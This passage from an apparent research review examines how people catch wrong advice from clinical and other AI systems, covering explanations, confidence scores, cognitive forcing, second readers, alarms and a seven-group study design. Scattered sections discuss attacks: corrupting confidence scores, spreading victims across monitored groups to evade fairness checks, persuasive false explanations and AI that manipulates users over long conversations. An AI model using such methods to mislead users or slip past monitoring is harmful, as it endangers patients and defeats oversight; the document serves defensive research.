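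The most misleading explanations resembled expert writing. The largest gap, 0.91, came from step-by-step reasoning with citations or statistics, a neutral tone and visual emphasis. The second largest, 0.86, came from a plain-text explanation that reframed the question and also used citations or statistics in a neutral tone. Flattery and sympathy generally earned less trust than neutrality. The exact ranking is unreliable because each of the 126 combinations the templates allow had only about 45 ratings of wrong answers on average. The finding that citations and statistics raised trust in nearly every subject is more reliable.

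Participants also lost little trust, even though three-quarters of the answers were wrong. Their trust fell by about 0.005 points per question, or 0.2 points over all 40 questions.

The experiment measured trust rather than decisions, so it does not show how many wrong answers people would have accepted. It also mainly compared wrong and right answers that both had explanations. Similar ratings could mean that the explanations were deceptive, or just that participants could not judge hard exam questions.

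### Confidence, stated accuracy and warnings

A confidence figure can help even when people can't follow the AI's reasoning, because they can use it to decide which answers to check. On the beer reviews used by Bansal and colleagues, the AI was right on 24 of the 25 reviews where it was most confident and on 18 of the other 25. A person who accepted the confident answers and judged the rest alone, at the unaided accuracy of 82%, would get 24 plus 20.5 right out of 50, or 89%.

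Participants who saw the AI's answer and confidence got exactly that score, but they may have reached it in another way. No group saw the answer without the confidence, so the experiment can't show how much the confidence contributed.

Jackson and colleagues found two studies that showed clinicians how certain an AI was. In one, this improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the AI appeared highly certain, possibly because they checked less. In the other, explanations helped experts but not non-experts when the AI was uncertain. People look harder when the AI's confidence is low, which helps only if they have enough skill.

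A stated accuracy is a cruder aid because it is the same for every case. It can change how willing people are to follow the AI, but it can't help them identify which answers to reject. In the face-matching experiment, people who were given a lower figure handled the AI's errors better and its correct answers slightly worse. Explanations of individual cases don't necessarily add much to a stated accuracy, though. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, 121 participants used an AI to diagnose patients. They detected 60% to 62% of infections whether they saw the AI's performance figures, the features behind its advice or similar examples, compared with 10% with a standard clinical rule.

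A warning about a known limit can be more precise than a general one. A clinician who reads "This model has not seen patients under 25" knows which cases to judge for herself. General warnings give her less to act on, and in the experiment with compromised assistants, users missed more than 90% of attacks despite a one-time notice. Even a precise warning covers only the limits developers know about, which rarely include a new fault.

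### When the confidence is wrong

People who use an AI's confidence well depend on that confidence being accurate. Suppose the AI still makes eight errors on the 50 beer reviews, but a fault or an attacker changes which answers look confident. The person still accepts the 25 most confident answers and judges the other 25 alone with 82% accuracy.

| Errors among the confident answers | Errors among the unsure answers | Her accuracy |
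|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 89% |
| 4 | 4 | 83% |
| 8 | 0 | 75% |

The AI is 84% accurate in every row, so testing its accuracy would not reveal a problem. Yet she loses 14 points and ends up less accurate than she would be alone. Her w falls from about 72% to zero because she now accepts every wrong answer. Someone who copied the AI on all 50 reviews would still score 84%.

The confidence scores of neural networks frequently do not match how often the models are right. This was true of the raw scores in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who corrected them using a separate set of reviews. Such a correction works for data that resemble the set used to make it. In a hospital, a new scanner or a gradual change in patients could make the correction wrong while the display looks the same. An attacker could try to cause the same hidden error, as in the attacks that keep an AI from deferring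 a case.

### Faults that fall on one group

Suppose an AI's accuracy drops from 90% to 60% for a tenth of patients, perhaps those scanned on one older machine, and stays at 90% for everyone else. Its average accuracy falls by only three points, to 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 60 = 87%. The table shows the effect on the clinician from the earlier worked example, who scores 80% alone, 95% when the AI is right and 40% when it is wrong.

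| Patients | AI | Clinician with AI | Clinician alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected tenth | 60% | 73.0% | 80% |
| Everyone else | 90% | 89.5% | 80% |
| All | 87% | 87.9% | 80% |

The team's average falls by less than two points and stays well above the clinician's own, but patients in the affected group would be better off if she ignored the AI.

Reporting results by group makes a fault that affects one group much easier to find. If the AI's average accuracy falls by three points, it takes about 400 scans for the fall to exceed twice the usual chance variation. Ten scans from the affected group could be enough, and those arrive within about 100 scans overall. The AI would typically get six of the ten right, and an AI that was still 90% accurate would do that badly only about 1% of the time. Both checks require someone to know the correct diagnoses.

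Fairness testing contributes to robustness mainly by revealing faults that affect some groups more than others, but it can only reveal differences between the groups it compares. A hospital that compares men with women and old with young won't detect a fault that affects one model of scanner. An attacker who knows which groups the hospital monitors can avoid detection by choosing victims spread across them.

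### Whether human review closes the gap

The experiment by Jabbour and co-workers gives reason to doubt that human reviewers will correct an AI's bias, though organisations often rely on them to do so. Clinicians were less accurate with the biased predictions than without AI, so their review did not cancel out the bias. They may still have done better than the biased models alone, in which case they reduced the harm without removing it.

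Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, describes in the University of Michigan article how review could make an existing gap worse. If doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women, a model trained on their records may learn to predict a lower risk for women. Clinicians who rely on that model could then miss even more cases in women.

The experiment by Liu and colleagues also works as a test of a fault that affects one group, because the AI's training data included no young defendants. In the pretrial task, the AI was 13.4 points less accurate for young defendants than for older ones. People working alone had a gap of 5.0 points. In nearly all conditions, people who had trained or worked with the AI had a significantly smaller gap than the AI did.

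The accuracy gap between the age groups narrowed mainly because people were less accurate than the AI on older defendants, and they were not significantly more accurate than it on younger ones. A fairness measure based only on the difference between the groups would have improved, although accuracy was not measurably higher for the group that the fault affected. The researchers chose the age limits to make the AI's gap large, so its size is not typical.

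## Other safeguards and what they cost

Explanations and confidence figures leave people free to accept the AI's answer at once. An organisation can also change when people see that answer, train them for the AI's failures, check their work, or add a second reader. Many of these safeguards make people follow the AI less, which helps when it is wrong and hurts when it is right. Suppose a safeguard raises w, accuracy with wrong advice, by g points and lowers c, accuracy with right advice, by k points. It then improves the team's average accuracy only if the AI's error rate is above

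k / (k + g)

A safeguard that gains 20 points and costs 5 pays only if the AI is wrong on more than one case in five.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

In Catalonia, prison officials use a program called RisCanvi to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. The program gives its rating first, and the officials confirm or modify it. They disagree with it 3.2% of the time, although only about 18% of the inmates it rates as high-risk reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people would resist a wrong rating better if they had to judge the case themselves first.

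In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three defendants and rated each one's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A supposed AI was right about the first two defendants and wrong about the third. One group saw the AI's rating before giving their own, and the other group saw it afterwards.

Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's wrong rating of the third defendant gave people little protection against it. Of the people who had not yet seen the rating, 66.2% judged correctly, compared with 36.8% of those who had, but the first figure only shows how well people did without the AI. When the group that judged first then saw the rating and had to confirm or modify it, only 43.2% gave the right answer. In the other group, 34.2% did so at the same step, and the difference was not statistically significant.

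Only 25 of 150 people adopted the AI's wrong rating. Most of the others who erred at that step chose "medium", so much of the harm from bad advice may come from making people unsure.

The trial in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) shows that deciding before seeing the AI's opinion can lower performance when the AI is good. Seventy American physicians worked through diagnostic cases with an assistant based on GPT-4. The assistant alone scored about as well as the physicians did with it. Physicians who saw its opinion first scored 85%, and those who answered before consulting it scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (95% interval 1.1 to 16).

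Deciding first also took longer, with an average of 688 seconds per case instead of 631. The difference was not significant, but the average rose to 723 seconds when the researchers left out six physicians who had not followed the procedure. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, reports several studies in which radiologists read faster but performed minimally worse when they saw the AI's marks from the start than when they saw them afterwards.

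If we take 3 points as the loss and the 9 points from the Spanish experiment as the gain, deciding first helps overall when the AI is wrong on more than a quarter of cases. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different tasks and neither is statistically distinguishable from zero. Both studies also examined ordinary error, without an attacker who adapted to the procedure.

The order is easy to undermine. Physicians in the trial who answered first pasted their answers into the assistant, which partly repeated their opinions despite instructions to analyse the case independently. In 48% of a sample of these cases, its list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses, compared with 3% when it went first. Withholding the physician's answer until the AI has produced its own would prevent this. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based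 mammography screening* describes a German programme in which radiologists could see on the worklist which mammograms the AI had classified as normal before opening them, and some chose their viewing software based on that classification.

### Making people think before they accept

Asking people for their own answer first is one kind of cognitive forcing, which means interrupting people to make them think about a case before accepting the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) compared three kinds with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified it correctly 75% of the time.

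Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. With forcing, participants had to make their own decision before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly, so the table combines them. The figures for a correct AI are calculated from the other two columns.

| Condition | AI right | AI wrong | All meals |
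|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40% | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 72% | 8% | 56% |
| Forcing | 67% | 27% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled accuracy when the AI was wrong, a gain of 19 points, but people still did far worse than those who had no AI. When the AI was right, forcing lowered accuracy by about 5 points. Vasconcelos also notes that forcing makes people rely less on correct predictions. Given these effects, forcing raises overall accuracy if the AI is wrong on more than about 21% of meals, though rounding in the published averages alone would allow a threshold anywhere from about 16% to 25%. The simulated AI was wrong on 25%, which explains why overall accuracy barely changed.

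Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. Those who trusted the AI more, or liked their design more, tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. An organisation that lets users choose the design they like most might well end up with a less protective one.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment on psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants. Three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of biased recommendations, particularly on participants who least enjoy effortful thinking. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a diabetes-prediction study by Li and co-workers in which explanations with guided reflection reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), too much interruption can increase mental load and lower performance.

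The results may be uneven partly because forcing makes people think about a decision but gives them little information to help them make it. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) points out that the AI still explains only the option it recommends. A clinician who has to pause over a wrong diagnosis therefore gets no help in finding the right one.

A gentler method is to have the AI describe a case instead of recommending an action. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to mental health crises. When a biased AI recommended an action, participants chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When it only flagged a feature of the case, their decisions remained as unbiased as they were without the AI. Participants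 didn't need the AI to correct them in this task, but where people do need correction, they could miss good advice because a flag is easy to disregard.

These experiments used faulty or biased suggestions, so they provide little evidence about attacks. *AI Watchdog* reports no known earlier test of forcing against an AI that manipulates people over a long conversation. An attacker who controls the explanation could even benefit from the extra attention, if the explanation is more convincing than the answer alone.

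### Practising with failures

Training could show people examples of the AI's mistakes before they rely on it. This might help because good experiences with an AI make people less careful. Kokje and colleagues describe a face-matching experiment by Fysh and Bindemann in which participants first saw only correct predictions from the AI for one round and got feedback on their own performance. The participants then relied on the AI more and made more errors when it was wrong.

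This doesn't show that a round with failures would have protected them. The most similar trials of training dealt with doctors' own reasoning errors and did not involve AI. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* reports one randomised trial in which mental health professionals made fewer diagnostic errors after training on biases, and a study in which similar training did not help medical students. In the GPT-4o trial, a general course on AI did not fully protect physicians from planted errors.

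Training people on the AI's most obvious mistakes could also make them trust it too little. In the attack on birdwatchers' trust, errors on easy photographs made people agree less with an accurate AI. A course should include cases where the AI is right and the trainee is wrong. Training can also prepare people only for known failures, and a software update or an attacker could change how the AI fails.

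### Known-answer cases and monitoring

Tag and colleagues proposed using "golden questions" in human-AI teams but did not test the method. The idea comes from crowdsourcing, where an employer mixes tasks with known answers into the work to check whether people are still doing it properly.

To test for overreliance, a planted case must come with wrong AI advice, because a reviewer who copies correct advice without looking gets full marks. Suppose a hospital makes one scan in twenty such a case, and a clinician normally catches 40% of the AI's errors. After 400 scans she has seen 20 planted cases, and the 95% interval around her catch rate is about 21 percentage points either way. Narrowing it to 10 points either way takes about 2,000 scans. The method would therefore detect a reviewer who has stopped looking much sooner than one who is gradually getting careless.

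The planted cases take up a twentieth of her working time, and their errors may lead her to reject good advice by making the AI seem worse than it is. They measure how well she catches errors that the hospital thought of, but an attacker's errors may be subtler.

Tag and colleagues also suggest using wearable and environmental sensors to detect stress, mental load and falling attention. The software could then hold back interruptions or give the person more help from the AI. More AI help is a doubtful remedy during an attack, because it makes an overloaded person depend more on a system that may be compromised. Giving the person fewer cases would be safer, but someone else would have to take the rest.

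### Brain signals and a misleading AI

In *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2025) used people's brain activity to correct a team's decisions. Participants in virtual reality watched the ground from a simulated drone and had 2.5 seconds to decide whether each object was a target. A coloured marker showed them the AI's opinion, which they knew was sometimes wrong. A cap of electrodes recorded their brain activity as they answered.

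The researchers analysed 17 people and simulated teams of up to eight by combining the answers and brain recordings of people who had worked separately. They compared a majority vote with methods that used a program's confidence scores, based on brain activity before the button press. The scores below are for teams of eight in the harder, low-light condition.

| Method of combining | AI wrong | AI right | All objects |
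|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 42.6% | 99.0% | 89.4% |
| Brain activity alone | 68.3% | about 96% | 91.4% |
| Brain activity and stated confidence | 63.2% | 99.6% | 93.3% |

Using brain activity alone gained 25.7 points when the AI was wrong. The 96% is calculated from the other results, which imply that the AI was wrong on about 17% of objects. By that calculation, the method loses 3 points when the AI is right, so it gives a net gain if the AI is wrong more than about 10% of the time. Adding people's stated confidence reduced the gain when the AI was wrong but removed the loss when it was right, so the combination is the better choice for most purposes.

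Baker and colleagues suggest that the brain's visual areas still registered the object correctly when people followed the wrong marker. If so, the method could not help against an attacker who alters the image itself, because there would be no correct impression to recover. The wrong markers also followed a fixed design, so the study did not test an attacker who adapts to the team.

The protection was also incomplete. The best individual in a team scored 82.6% with wrong markers, well above the 68.3%, although a real team might not know in advance who that was. The 11.7 million simulated decisions all reuse the same 17 people and about 26 objects with wrong markers, so the evidence is weaker than the number of decisions suggests. Nobody has yet shown that the method works live in this experiment's setting, with people who can talk to one another.

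### A second reader

A second model or person can catch an error that the first one makes, provided that they don't both make it. Suppose two readers each misread 10% of scans. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. In general, if each is wrong with probability p and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both are wrong is

p² + ρ·p·(1 − p)

| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Readers disagree |
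|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 18.0% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 12.6% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 7.2% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% |

With a correlation of 0.6, the second reader prevents less than half of the first one's errors, even if someone resolves every disagreement correctly. With a correlation of 1, it prevents none, although the perfect agreement looks reassuring. More independent readers disagree more often, so someone has to settle more disagreements, up to 18 scans in 100 here. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye photographs, likewise notes that a person who settles disagreements can correct the AI only where the human readers don't share its error.

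People stop judging independently once they see the same advice. In the drone study, when the markers were wrong, majority votes got slightly worse as the team grew, from 46.5% with two people to 42.6% with eight. When the markers were right, majority votes improved from 91.7% to 99.0%. In the trivia experiment by Musaffar and colleagues, the three students on each team could discuss the AI's answers, but the stronger attack still lowered their scores.

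Two models that learned from the same data may share weaknesses, and an attacker has an incentive to look for inputs that fool both. A scan altered to show a convincing false tumour could also fool a second radiologist. A reader with a different source of information, such as the patient's earlier scans, offers better protection.

### Alarms and working without the AI

Software can also raise an alarm when a scan looks unlike the AI's training data, so that the clinician reads it without the AI's advice. None of the experiments above tested such an alarm, but we can use the earlier worked example to estimate how well it would have to work. The clinician scores 80% alone, 40% when the AI is wrong and 89.5% on a normal day. Suppose the alarm goes off for 90% of the scans on which a fault or attack makes the AI wrong, and for 5% of all others.

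If one scan in a thousand is affected, the alarm goes off falsely about 55 times for each real problem it catches. Each false alarm lowers her accuracy on that scan by 9.5 points, and each correct one raises it by 40 points. The alarm therefore improves her overall accuracy only if more than about 1.3% of scans are affected. Halving the false alarms would halve that threshold.

If the whole system seems faulty, the clinician can switch the AI off. This lowers her accuracy by 9.5 points if the AI was working normally and raises it by 12.5 points if the AI's accuracy had dropped to 50%. On accuracy alone, she should switch it off once she thinks a fault of that size is at least 43% likely, rather than wait for proof or react to the first odd highlight.

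This assumes that she still scores 80% alone. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* found that people who had worked with a biased AI went on making its errors without it. Regular unaided practice might preserve her skill, but she would lose the AI's help on every practice scan. A team that readily switches the AI off would also help an attacker who wants it off.

### When rare protection is worth the price

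A manager could object that safeguards slow work and lead people to reject good advice on every normal day, and that this outweighs the protection they give on the few days when the AI fails or is attacked. The numbers often support this objection for safeguards that are always on.

| Change | Points lost, AI right | Points gained, AI wrong | Pays if AI errors exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain activity instead of majority vote (Baker and colleagues) | 3 | 26 | 10% |
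| Forcing instead of immediate advice (Buçinca and colleagues) | 5 | 19 | 21% |
| No AI instead of immediate advice (Buçinca and colleagues) | 32 | 41 | 44% |

If the forcing results carried over to an AI that is normally wrong on 5% of cases and on 50% during a fault, permanent forcing would raise overall accuracy only if the AI were faulty more than a third of the time. With no faults, it would lower accuracy by about 4 points. At the pace of the physicians who answered first and followed the procedure, a clinic would also finish only about 87 cases in the time it would otherwise take to finish 100.

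The objection is weaker when some errors are more serious than others. If a wrong decision after bad advice did ten times as much harm as one after good advice, forcing would do more good than harm once the AI was wrong on 2.6% of cases. A factor of ten could be realistic when an attacker chooses the victim, but an organisation would have to justify it rather than assume it.

Using a safeguard only on some cases can also reduce the time and accuracy lost to it. Suppose the AI is wrong on 10% of cases, and half of its errors fall in an identifiable fifth of them. The error rate in that fifth is 25%, which is high enough for forcing to do more good than harm, and everyone can work at full speed on the rest. This suits ordinary faults better than attacks, because an attacker who learns which cases get the extra check will target the others. Checking some of the remaining cases at random would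 make that harder, but would take extra time and lose some accuracy on each case chosen.

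## How to design a study that measures robustness

Many of the estimates above, such as the break-even point for deciding before seeing the AI's answer, combine results from different experiments. A single study could measure a safeguard's gains and losses on the same cases by having the AI work for some participants and fail for others.

Studies that measure the robustness of human-AI teams are rare. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations up to December 2023 considered how people interact with the system. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes evaluating whole systems in the setting where people use them as "largely a green field". In medicine, Hekler and Buettner (2026) report in *Toward trustworthy healthcare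 AI* that only 22 of 521 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration had gone through a randomised trial. They partly blame academic incentives, because a paper in which an AI beats physicians attracts more attention than one about how the two work together.

### Seven groups

Suppose researchers want to know whether explanations help clinicians who read scans with an AI. They randomly assign each clinician to one of seven groups. Group 7 reads scans without AI, and the other six differ in what the AI shows and in whether it is working.

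| | Working AI | Faulty AI | Attacked AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
| Answer and explanation | Group 4 | Group 5 | Group 6 |

Everyone reads the same 90 scans in three blocks of 30. The researchers already know the right diagnosis for each scan. In the first block, the AI works normally and is wrong on three scans (10%). In the second, it still works normally for groups 1 and 4 but is wrong on 15 scans for the other four AI groups. In the third, it works normally again for everyone who has it. At 30 scans an hour, this takes three hours.

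| Comparison in the second block | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Group 1 with group 2 | How much accuracy the team loses in a fault |
| Group 2 with group 7 | Whether a faulty AI is worse than no AI |
| Group 2 with group 3 | Whether an attack does more harm than the same number of ordinary errors |
| Group 2 with group 5 | Whether explanations help during a fault |
| The loss from group 1 to 2 with the loss from group 4 to 5 | Whether explanations make the team more robust |
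| The effect of explanations in groups 2 and 5 with their effect in groups 3 and 6 | Whether explanations still help under attack |

Groups 1 and 4 read all three blocks so that practice and tiredness affect them as much as everyone else. Neither the drone experiments nor the experiment in which Lu and colleagues attacked people's trust had such a group. The groups that see only an answer are realistic, since Hekler and Buettner note that most diagnostic AI in clinical use gives a result or a risk score without an explanation.

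### Why the interaction matters

In the earlier worked example, the clinician was right on 95% of the scans the AI got right and 40% of the scans the AI got wrong. Suppose explanations raise the 40% to 50% and leave the 95% unchanged.

| | Working AI (90% right) | Faulty AI (50% right) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 89.5% | 67.5% | 22 points |
| Answer and explanation | 90.5% | 72.5% | 18 points |
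| Gain from explanations | 1 point | 5 points | |

Explanations add 1 point to team performance when the AI works and 5 points when it is faulty. Statisticians call this 4-point difference an interaction. It is how much explanations reduce the drop in performance when the AI is faulty, so it shows whether they make the team more robust. A study with only a working AI would have to detect a 1-point gain, and would probably show no benefit from explanations.

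The study still needs the simpler comparison between groups 2 and 5 in addition to the interaction. If explanations added 5 points whether or not the AI was working, the interaction would be zero, even though clinicians would do better with explanations during a fault. If explanations added 6 points when the AI was working and 2 during a fault, they would help in both cases but make the drop 4 points larger.

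Researchers should also report accuracy when the advice is right (c) and when it is wrong (w), because the interaction in overall accuracy partly reflects how often the AI is wrong. In the table, explanations help equally with every wrong output, so they raise overall accuracy more during the fault only because there are more wrong outputs. An attack could change how much explanations help with each wrong output. If they raise w from 40% to 50% for ordinary errors but only from 40% to 42% when an attacker picks the errors, they lose most of their protective effect, and only a comparison limited to wrong advice would show this clearly.

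### Adding transparency and fairness

The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, lists what a transparent product should tell its users. According to Hekler and Buettner, the instructions required by Article 13 must cover the system's accuracy and limits, its known risks, its performance for particular groups of patients, and the input data it needs. The researchers could give half the clinicians in each AI group a page with this information and the other half a page that explains only how to operate the program. Measuring the page's average effect requires no extra participants, because all six AI groups contribute to the comparison. Finding out whether the page helps more during a fault would require many more participants.

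To measure how well clinicians understand the AI, researchers can ask them after each block how many of the last 30 outputs were right and which kind of patient the AI handled worst. A rating of how transparent the AI seems would not show whether they understood it. In the faulty block, 15 of the 30 outputs are right, so a clinician who answers "25" has overestimated by ten. The questions may make clinicians more watchful in the next block, so every AI group has to answer them.

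To assess fairness, the researchers name the patient groups in advance and report c, w and overall accuracy for each. If they make the AI err equally often in every group, any difference in w between groups comes from the clinicians or the difficulty of the scans, and the unaided readings help separate the two. If they concentrate the errors in one group, the study measures how well clinicians protect that group from them.

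When a study compares several patient groups, the lowest result tends to understate how well clinicians perform in that group. Suppose clinicians' true rate of catching AI errors is 45% in each of four groups, and the study has 45 wrong outputs per group. By chance alone, the lowest of the four observed rates will average about 37%. Researchers therefore need an uncertainty interval around the worst group's result, and ideally a second sample to confirm it.

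### Choosing the fault

Each type of fault needs its own groups, so one study can't cover them all. Missed cancers and false alarms can share a group if researchers report them separately, because the radiologists Bernstein and colleagues tested had very different baseline error rates for the two. Researchers can estimate accuracy during an outage from group 7, whose clinicians work without AI, instead of adding another group. Clinicians who lose their AI in the middle of a shift might do worse than group 7, though.

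The fault's severity also matters. Users may soon notice a fault that makes the AI wrong on half of all scans, but might take weeks to notice one that makes it wrong on a quarter. With enough participants, the researchers could test several error rates, as Joint Activity Testing does, to see whether performance declines steadily or collapses.

Researchers should show each scan with correct advice to some clinicians and wrong advice to others. Otherwise, the scans with wrong advice may be harder than the rest. Researchers should also draw the wrong advice from a large pool of scans, because a result from 15 scans that everyone sees might depend on a few unusual patients. This design requires choosing the errors by hand, which makes the study less realistic. A real model's errors tend to cluster on hard cases, so a study that spreads them evenly will probably overstate how well clinicians catch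 them.

A fault can start suddenly or gradually. If it starts suddenly, the second block should follow the first without a break, because a break might lead clinicians to expect a change. A gradual fault needs its own comparison group. If the AI's error rate climbs steadily from 10% to 50% over 30 scans, it makes about nine errors, compared with 15 if the rate jumps to 50% at once. Clinicians might then lose less accuracy only because they saw fewer errors.

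### Choosing the attack

The faulty AI and the attacked AI make the same number of errors in the second block. The trivia experiment by Musaffar and colleagues didn't match the error counts, so it couldn't separate the effect of the attacker's skill from the effect of inaccuracy alone.

Researchers choose what else to match between groups based on the question they want to answer. To measure the harm an attacker does by choosing the cases, they let the attacker pick the 15 scans in group 3 and pick the 15 scans in group 2 at random. In the earlier example, the attacker's choice of scans lowered the team's performance by 12 points. To measure the harm done by a persuasive false explanation, they use the same 15 scans and the same wrong answers in groups 5 and 6, and change only the explanation.

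If the attack alters the images, group 7 also has to read some of them. Otherwise the researchers might blame overreliance for errors that clinicians would have made without the AI.

A fixed attack uses a list of errors the researchers prepare in advance. Other laboratories can repeat it exactly, but it may understate what a determined attacker could do. An adaptive attacker chooses each error after seeing which advice the clinician has accepted so far. It should also be limited to 15 errors. Its results apply only to the program the researchers used. A cautious plan would begin with a fixed attack and, if clinicians resist it, add an adaptive one.

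Researchers have to state what the attacker knows and can change. An attacker who can alter only the input image has to accept whatever explanation the AI produces, while an attacker who controls the display can write a convincing explanation. The simulated attacker should know about any safeguard being tested, because a real attacker could buy the product and study it.

### Outcomes beyond accuracy

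Without a time limit, clinicians can guard against AI errors by checking everything the AI tells them, which they couldn't do on a normal shift. The study should therefore set a realistic limit and report the time per scan and the number of correct diagnoses per hour.

Researchers can measure detection by adding an on-screen button for reporting a problem with the AI. Groups 1 and 4 need the button too. If 40% of clinicians with an attacked AI press it, but 25% of those with a working AI also do, the attack accounts for only 15 of the 40 percentage points.

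Some clinicians will never report the fault, and leaving them out of the average makes detection look faster than it was. If 10 of 40 clinicians report the fault after eight scans on average, and the other 30 don't report it during the 30-scan block, an average detection time of eight scans describes only the quarter who noticed. It is more accurate to report that 25% had noticed by the end of the block.

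The third block measures recovery. The researchers compare c and w in groups 2 and 3 with those in group 1 during the same block, because comparing clinicians with their own first block would mix the effects of distrust with those of practice and tiredness. A lower c in groups 2 and 3 would mean that clinicians were still rejecting good advice after the AI was repaired.

With so many outcomes, a few will look significant by chance, so researchers should name one main outcome before they start. A good choice is w under a stated fault.

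### How many people

Suppose clinicians catch 40% of wrong outputs without explanations, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 50%. They accept a 5% chance of finding an effect where none exists, and want an 80% chance of finding a real one of this size. The number of wrong outputs needed in each arm, meaning each group in the comparison, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 384

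The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

This would be enough if each wrong output went to a different clinician. When one clinician sees several, the results resemble each other, because some people are more careful than others. With m wrong outputs per clinician and a correlation of ρ between them, the researchers have to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If each clinician reads 30 scans and the AI is wrong on 10% of them, each clinician sees three wrong outputs. With a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 1.4, so each arm needs about 538 wrong outputs, or roughly 180 clinicians.

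Detecting an interaction takes more participants. To test whether explanations help less under attack than in a fault, researchers subtract one difference from another, so the result includes chance variation from four arms instead of two. For an interaction of 10 points, this doubles the number needed per arm to about 360, or 1,440 clinicians in all. Real interactions may well be smaller. If explanations add 10 points in a fault and 5 under attack, the interaction is 5 points, and detecting it takes about four times as many clinicians.

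| Design | Wrong outputs per clinician | Clinicians needed for a 10-point effect | Clinicians needed for a 10-point interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations for some clinicians only | 3 | 360 | 1,440 |
| Explanations for some clinicians only | 15 | 195 | 780 |
| Explanations on half of each clinician's scans | 6 | 103 | 410 |
| Explanations on half of each clinician's scans | 15 | 41 | 164 |

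Showing each clinician five times as many errors reduces the number of clinicians needed by less than half. With separate groups, the study needs at least about 77 clinicians per arm, however many errors each one sees. If the correlation is 0.4 instead of 0.2, which is possible if some clinicians notice the fault and others don't, the 195 in the second row becomes about 340. A small pilot study could estimate the correlation first.

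Giving every clinician explanations on half the scans greatly reduces the number of clinicians needed, because each serves as their own comparison. The drawback is that clinicians who learn from the explanations where the AI errs will remember this on the other scans, which makes explanations look less useful than they are. Each clinician should still work under only one AI condition, because someone who has been through an attack can't go back to trusting the AI as before. If each clinician with a faulty or attacked AI saw 15 wrong outputs, the study would need about 82 clinicians in each of those two groups. Adding similar numbers with a working AI and with no AI brings the total to about 330, fewer than the 457 clinicians in the experiment on biased models by Jabbour and co-workers.

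Detecting a change in w takes fewer scans than detecting the resulting change in overall accuracy. By the same formula, the researchers would need about 14,100 scans per arm to detect the 1-point gain in overall accuracy with a working AI, even if every reading were independent. To detect the underlying rise in w from 40% to 50%, they would need 3,840 scans with the working AI, or 768 with an AI that is wrong half the time.

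Results for individual patient groups will be less precise. If one of the three wrong outputs each clinician sees comes from a smaller patient group, an arm of 180 clinicians provides 180 such cases, which is enough to detect a difference of about 15 points in that group, but not 10.

### What could make the results misleading

The normal first block partly makes up for the high error rate in the second, because clinicians see the AI work reliably before they encounter the fault. Researchers who want errors to be rare can plant only one per clinician, but each arm then needs 384 clinicians, compared with about 97 when each clinician sees 15 errors.

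Low stakes in a study are harder to fix. Paying a bonus for correct answers and deducting a larger amount for wrong ones discourages carelessness, but it doesn't reproduce the fear of being sued or of harming a patient. A study in a hospital's training simulator, with the usual records and interruptions, would come closer to real working conditions.

Online workers are cheap and easy to recruit, and they are adequate for testing whether a display is confusing or an attack works at all. But they can't be used to measure a clinician's w, which depends on medical skill. Tajima cites an experiment with 223 dermatologists in which those with more medical experience relied on the AI less. Clinicians from a single hospital aren't ideal either. Hekler and Buettner cite a review which found that most randomised trials of AI in clinical practice took place at one centre, which makes it doubtful that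 the results hold elsewhere.

Simulated users cost even less, but they follow their designer's rule for when to trust the AI, so they can't show how people behave. Language models playing clinicians have a similar problem because they don't get tired or worry about blame. Even if their results match human results on one task, they may not match under a new kind of attack. Both are useful for rehearsing a study and discarding weak attacks before asking clinicians for three hours of their time.

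Researchers can also replace the AI with a hidden human operator, in what is called a "Wizard of Oz" study. The drone experiments did this for their artificial pilot. This lets researchers control exactly when the AI fails, but a person acting as an AI may fail in ways that a real one wouldn't. The National Academies suggests combining these studies with recordings of participants thinking aloud.

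Weidinger and colleagues recommend comparing a product's test results from before release with what happens afterwards, and revising the tests accordingly. Their example is AI-written code that runs correctly but that users often misunderstand, which would justify testing how readable the code is. Similarly, if a hospital's incident reports show that clinicians keep missing a kind of AI error, the next study should include that kind of error.

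### Deceiving the participants

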